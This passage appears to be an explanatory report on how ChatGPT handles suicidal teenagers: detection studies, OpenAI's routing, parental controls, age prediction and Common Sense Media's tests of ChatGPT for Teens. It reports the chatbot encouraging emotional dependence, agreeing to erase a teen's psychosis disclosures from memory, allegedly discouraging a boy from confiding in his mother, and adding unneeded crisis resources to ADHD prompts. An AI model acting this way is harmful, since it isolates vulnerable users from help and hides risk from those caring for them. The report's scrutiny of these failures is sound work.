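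Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested much longer conversations in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They inserted statements that did or did not express suicidal thoughts up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic ones, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to tell them apart. In every family of models, accuracy fell as the statements came later in the conversation, while the clinicians' accuracy stayed level. Eight of the nine proprietary models were still more accurate than the clinicians at 200 turns. The content of the earlier conversation affected accuracy more than length alone. In the therapy transcripts, repeating the instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models still had the relevant text but gave it too little weight. The study measured only detection, though,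 and a model that detects a risk can still respond badly.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 25 models, 35 percent of replies that fully recognised a crisis still left out at least one recommended step towards help. Models scored 68.5 percent on conversations of several turns and 74.2 percent on single messages. This gap is only weak evidence that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, because nearly all the longer conversations had just three user messages and the two groups used different scenarios.

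Other results favour the newer models. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in various configurations on 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, almost 99 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on suicide, with 96.4. One K-Bench author now works at OpenAI, but the type of conversation more likely explains the contrast with Oxford. The simulated people in K-Bench come to talk about their difficulties, while the Oxford user mostly asks about dinner. More conversation can even help. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of a model acknowledging risk rose by 62 percent roughly every two turns as users disclosed more.

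The 2026 tests suggest that OpenAI's models now do well when distress is the subject of a conversation, but much less well when it comes up during a conversation about something else. This matters for teenagers because they often use ChatGPT for homework. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reported that chatbots missed similar signs on teen accounts. None of these studies tested months of daily use with memory on, which is how Adam Raine used GPT-4o.

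### Does routing fix the problem?

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would start sending some conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, when it detected signs of acute distress. It would do this whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and reasoning models, which spend longer working through the context before they answer. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

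By late September, OpenAI was testing a broader version of this routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)) that "sensitive and emotional topics" could trigger a switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5. The routing worked message by message, and each switch was temporary.

Turley was addressing "strong reactions" to GPT-4o's responses. He did not list the complaints, but users who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o had obvious grounds to object, because another model could answer halfway through a personal conversation. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", so it was up to users to find out.

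In October, OpenAI listed routing to "safer models" among the changes it had completed. Its May 2026 post on gradual risk does not mention routing, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT still uses it for distressed users.

Routing could help with the failure in OpenAI's hotline example. Once someone has clearly stated suicidal intent, a model that follows the rules more reliably is less likely to give an unsafe reply later. But the new model presumably continues the same conversation, including any bad replies already in it. Because routing happens message by message, a calmer-sounding message could also return the user to the original model. Vowels and colleagues found that higher reasoning settings did not improve risk handling on average, although they did not test ChatGPT's router.

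The larger weakness of routing is that it does nothing until the system detects distress, and a week before announcing it, OpenAI had admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated severity. OpenAI's announcements give no figure for how many distressed users the router misses. Better training of the default model avoids this problem because it applies to every message. Safety summaries are better suited to signs of distress spread across several chats, but they also depend on a model recognising that an earlier remark was worth recording.

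## What has OpenAI changed for teenagers, and does it work?

Routing and better training apply to users of any age. Since the Raines sued, OpenAI has also introduced parental controls, age prediction, under-18 principles in the Model Spec, and a teen version of ChatGPT. It announced age prediction on 16 September 2025, the day Matthew Raine testified in the Senate, and launched parental controls on 29 September.

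### Parental controls

A parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 can link their ChatGPT accounts if either sends an invitation and the other accepts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off voice mode, memory or image generation, and stop OpenAI from using the teenager's conversations to train its models. Linking also turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn this filter off.

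The other limits depend on the parent changing the settings. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists model training as on by default, memory as on in most places, and quiet hours as off. A parent who links the accounts and does nothing else gets the filter and the safety alerts.

Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations or follow activity as it happens, so they depend on alerts from OpenAI. Automated systems look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small, trained team reviews what they find. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The alert briefly describes the type of concern, without a transcript. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm and preferred that to staying silent. OpenAI said in *Building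 towards age prediction* (2025) that it might also involve the police in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent.

An alert therefore depends on OpenAI's classifiers, which sometimes underestimate danger, and on a reviewer who agrees with them.

Teenagers can unlink their accounts whenever they like. OpenAI notifies the parent, who then loses the controls and the alerts. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, said the company "wanted to balance teen privacy" with giving parents enough information to act, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*.

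### Age prediction

OpenAI does not verify ages when people sign up. Age prediction is meant to catch teenagers who enter an adult's date of birth and would otherwise get the adult version of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced a general rollout in *Our approach to age prediction* on 20 January 2026. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of the account, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. OpenAI says the system defaults to the under-18 experience when it lacks information or confidence.

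Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age predictions on the account.

The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If OpenAI wrongly moves a linked teenager to an adult account, the parent cannot verify the child's age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Only the teenager can, and a teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to. OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rate for either mistake.

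### The under-18 principles and ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for how ChatGPT should treat users it knows or believes to be 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and support, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. ChatGPT should take extra care with suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, eating and body image, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Outsiders can test ChatGPT against these principles, but they describe what OpenAI calls "intended" behaviour, which it still has to train its models to follow.

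OpenAI then launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings, filters and interface features, not a separate app or model, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. (The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.) Users get the teen version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if age prediction places them under 18.

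Much of what OpenAI has changed for teenagers concerns schoolwork. Study Mode guides a student with questions and hints, and parents can schedule Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also promised break reminders, warnings before a teenager uploads a sensitive image, and alerts to parents about eating disorders. Under the updated principles, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

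Mashable asked Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, about the launch. Before parents trusted the new protections, Torney wanted "evidence that they work", including independent tests, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*. He also warned parents not to assume that their child had the teen version, because age prediction can mistake a teenager for an adult. The expert quote in Mashable's December article did not include a specific way the system could fail. It is unclear whether Ruiz interviewed Torney.

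### Would these measures have reached Adam Raine?

None of these changes existed when Adam died in April 2025. Today a 16-year-old who gave his real age would get ChatGPT for Teens and the under-18 principles without his parents doing anything. If he had signed up as an adult, he would get them only if age prediction worked. One of the Raines' main allegations is that ChatGPT advised Adam, while he was in crisis, not to open up to his mother. That advice would plainly conflict with the principles, which call for encouraging offline support.

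Parents can get alerts only if they first link their account to their teenager's, and the teenager must agree to the link and keep it. Parents also need the link to control settings such as quiet hours and memory. Without it, only the teenager can set quiet hours. An alert might have mattered most in the last weeks of Adam's life, when, according to the complaint, he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. But Matthew Raine said ChatGPT began as a homework helper, and parents who see it that way have little reason to set up crisis alerts.

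### Objections and OpenAI's replies

Soon after the August launch, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute argued that parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them (*What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*). Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls" (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026). That is a fair answer for the filters and ChatGPT's own replies, but not for alerts, because parents who have not linked an account never receive them.

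Teenagers can also avoid the measures by unlinking their accounts from their parents' or claiming to be adults. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it conceded that its guardrails are "not foolproof", and it recommends that parents talk to their children about using AI. It notifies parents about unlinking and uses age prediction to catch false ages, so much of its response to these workarounds depends on how well age prediction works.

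The changes raise privacy objections because staff may review a distressed teenager's messages and an adult may have to provide a selfie to use the full product. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticises OpenAI for calling the selfie check fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometric. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict. OpenAI says it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they do, and that it limits what it tells parents. This doesn't explain why it trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, which doesn't protect anyone in a crisis.

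Meetali Jain, executive director of Tech Justice Law, objected that nobody can hold OpenAI to its word if it polices itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI has started publishing under-18 safety test results in its system cards, which gives outsiders more to examine, but the company still designs and runs those tests.

### Common Sense Media's tests

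The institute published the most extensive outside test of the teen version on 7 October 2026. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT teen accounts, about half before the launch, from 13 July to 17 August, and the rest after it, from 25 August to 28 September. They used the same prompts on similar accounts in both periods. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

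Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused explicit sexual and romantic roleplay, and generally did not give instructions for self-harm or plans for restricting food. Clinicians judged much of its crisis replies to be sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. On eating disorders, for example, it recognised physical danger signs and repeatedly told a fictional 13-year-old to tell her mother and see a doctor.

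ChatGPT was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. The figures below are for the 201 prompts, except in the last row.

| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
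| Named a hotline (suicide and self-harm prompts only) | 88% | 77% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists thought necessary. It also fell short of the institute's 95 percent standard on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. The share of replies about depression that included a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent.

The rise in replies that mention a trusted adult is an improvement, and it addresses the isolation that the Raines describe. For some teenagers with depression but no immediate danger, an adult may be more useful than a hotline. But the drop in hotline referrals on suicide prompts is hard to defend, because ChatGPT could have recommended both. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the crisis prompts also contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards only 13 percent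 did.

Other results conflicted with the principles on emotional dependence. ChatGPT turned down a teenager's romantic interest but offered to keep chatting as before. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much they used it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In a test involving signs of psychosis, it agreed to delete the teenager's disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. They could leave Study Hours by deleting a tag from the message and get around quiet hours by changing a setting on the device.

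The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work. The rating reflects how severe each harm could be and how likely it is, not an average of the results, so ChatGPT could receive it despite good results on sexual roleplay. Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" the previous October, but the tests have changed since then, so the harsher rating does not show that ChatGPT became more dangerous.

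OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) had argued against excluding teenagers. It compared a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18, and said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. Those benefits are a reason to fix the safeguards, but they don't show that the current ones are adequate.

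### The missing alerts

To test parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four fictional teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from early on, but none produced an alert.

Testers did receive four alerts on two other accounts during the main tests. Before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and another three days after. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) put the later result in its headline, but the lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. Two in 450 is a poor measure of failure because nobody would want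 an alert for every message, and the psychiatrists thought only 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource.

OpenAI's explanation was that parent and teen accounts had not finished linking during much of the testing. A representative told Tech Times UK that identity checks, which prevent OpenAI from connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, can take several hours. The company has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once accounts are linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute stood by its findings. It replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, about the delay OpenAI had given it, but did not publish how many accounts this was.

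The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a long history of sensitive conversations rather than the seriousness of any one conversation. The evidence for this is weak. The accounts that produced alerts had more history, but the examples the institute published after the launch also came from a paid account, while the new accounts were free. The institute dates the suicide alert to 28 August, only three days into the second round of testing. A delay in linking, a difference between free and paid accounts, or decisions by OpenAI's reviewers could also explain some of the missing alerts.

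Even by OpenAI's own description, a parent who links accounts one evening because a child seems to be in danger may get no alerts that night. The institute reports that with some mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent got a phone call within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

### Age prediction and the limits of the tests

The institute also tested age prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers ran about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle school, puberty and needing a lift from their parents. Some told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. It acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teen version.

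OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that it deliberately uses several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks. It says users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. A seven-day test therefore cannot show that the system would never have caught these accounts. But OpenAI had promised to default to the under-18 experience when unsure, and a user claiming to be 13 on an account registered to an adult is an obvious reason to be unsure.

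OpenAI also disputed the referral results, telling Fried that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching under-18 users during the period. Both findings could be true, since ChatGPT might show more hotlines overall while missing more of the cases that need one. In the institute's tests, it gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them. OpenAI said it had designed Study Hours to be flexible, so the ability to leave was intentional.

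The institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen version may not be the cause of every difference. It also acknowledged that its testers were adults posing as teenagers, worked only from the San Francisco Bay Area, did not test voice mode, and did not measure how consistently they scored replies. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, though that would be more of a concern if the rating had been favourable.

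### Changes since October

OpenAI updated its help page to warn parents that alerts may not work for a few hours after accounts are linked, but the update does not shorten the delay. In November it began gradually introducing notices that tell parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends a teenager's account over possible violence to others, and the rollout is still under way. The late October version of *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* did not include these notices. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Common Sense Media appears to have published a retest of the self-harm alerts.
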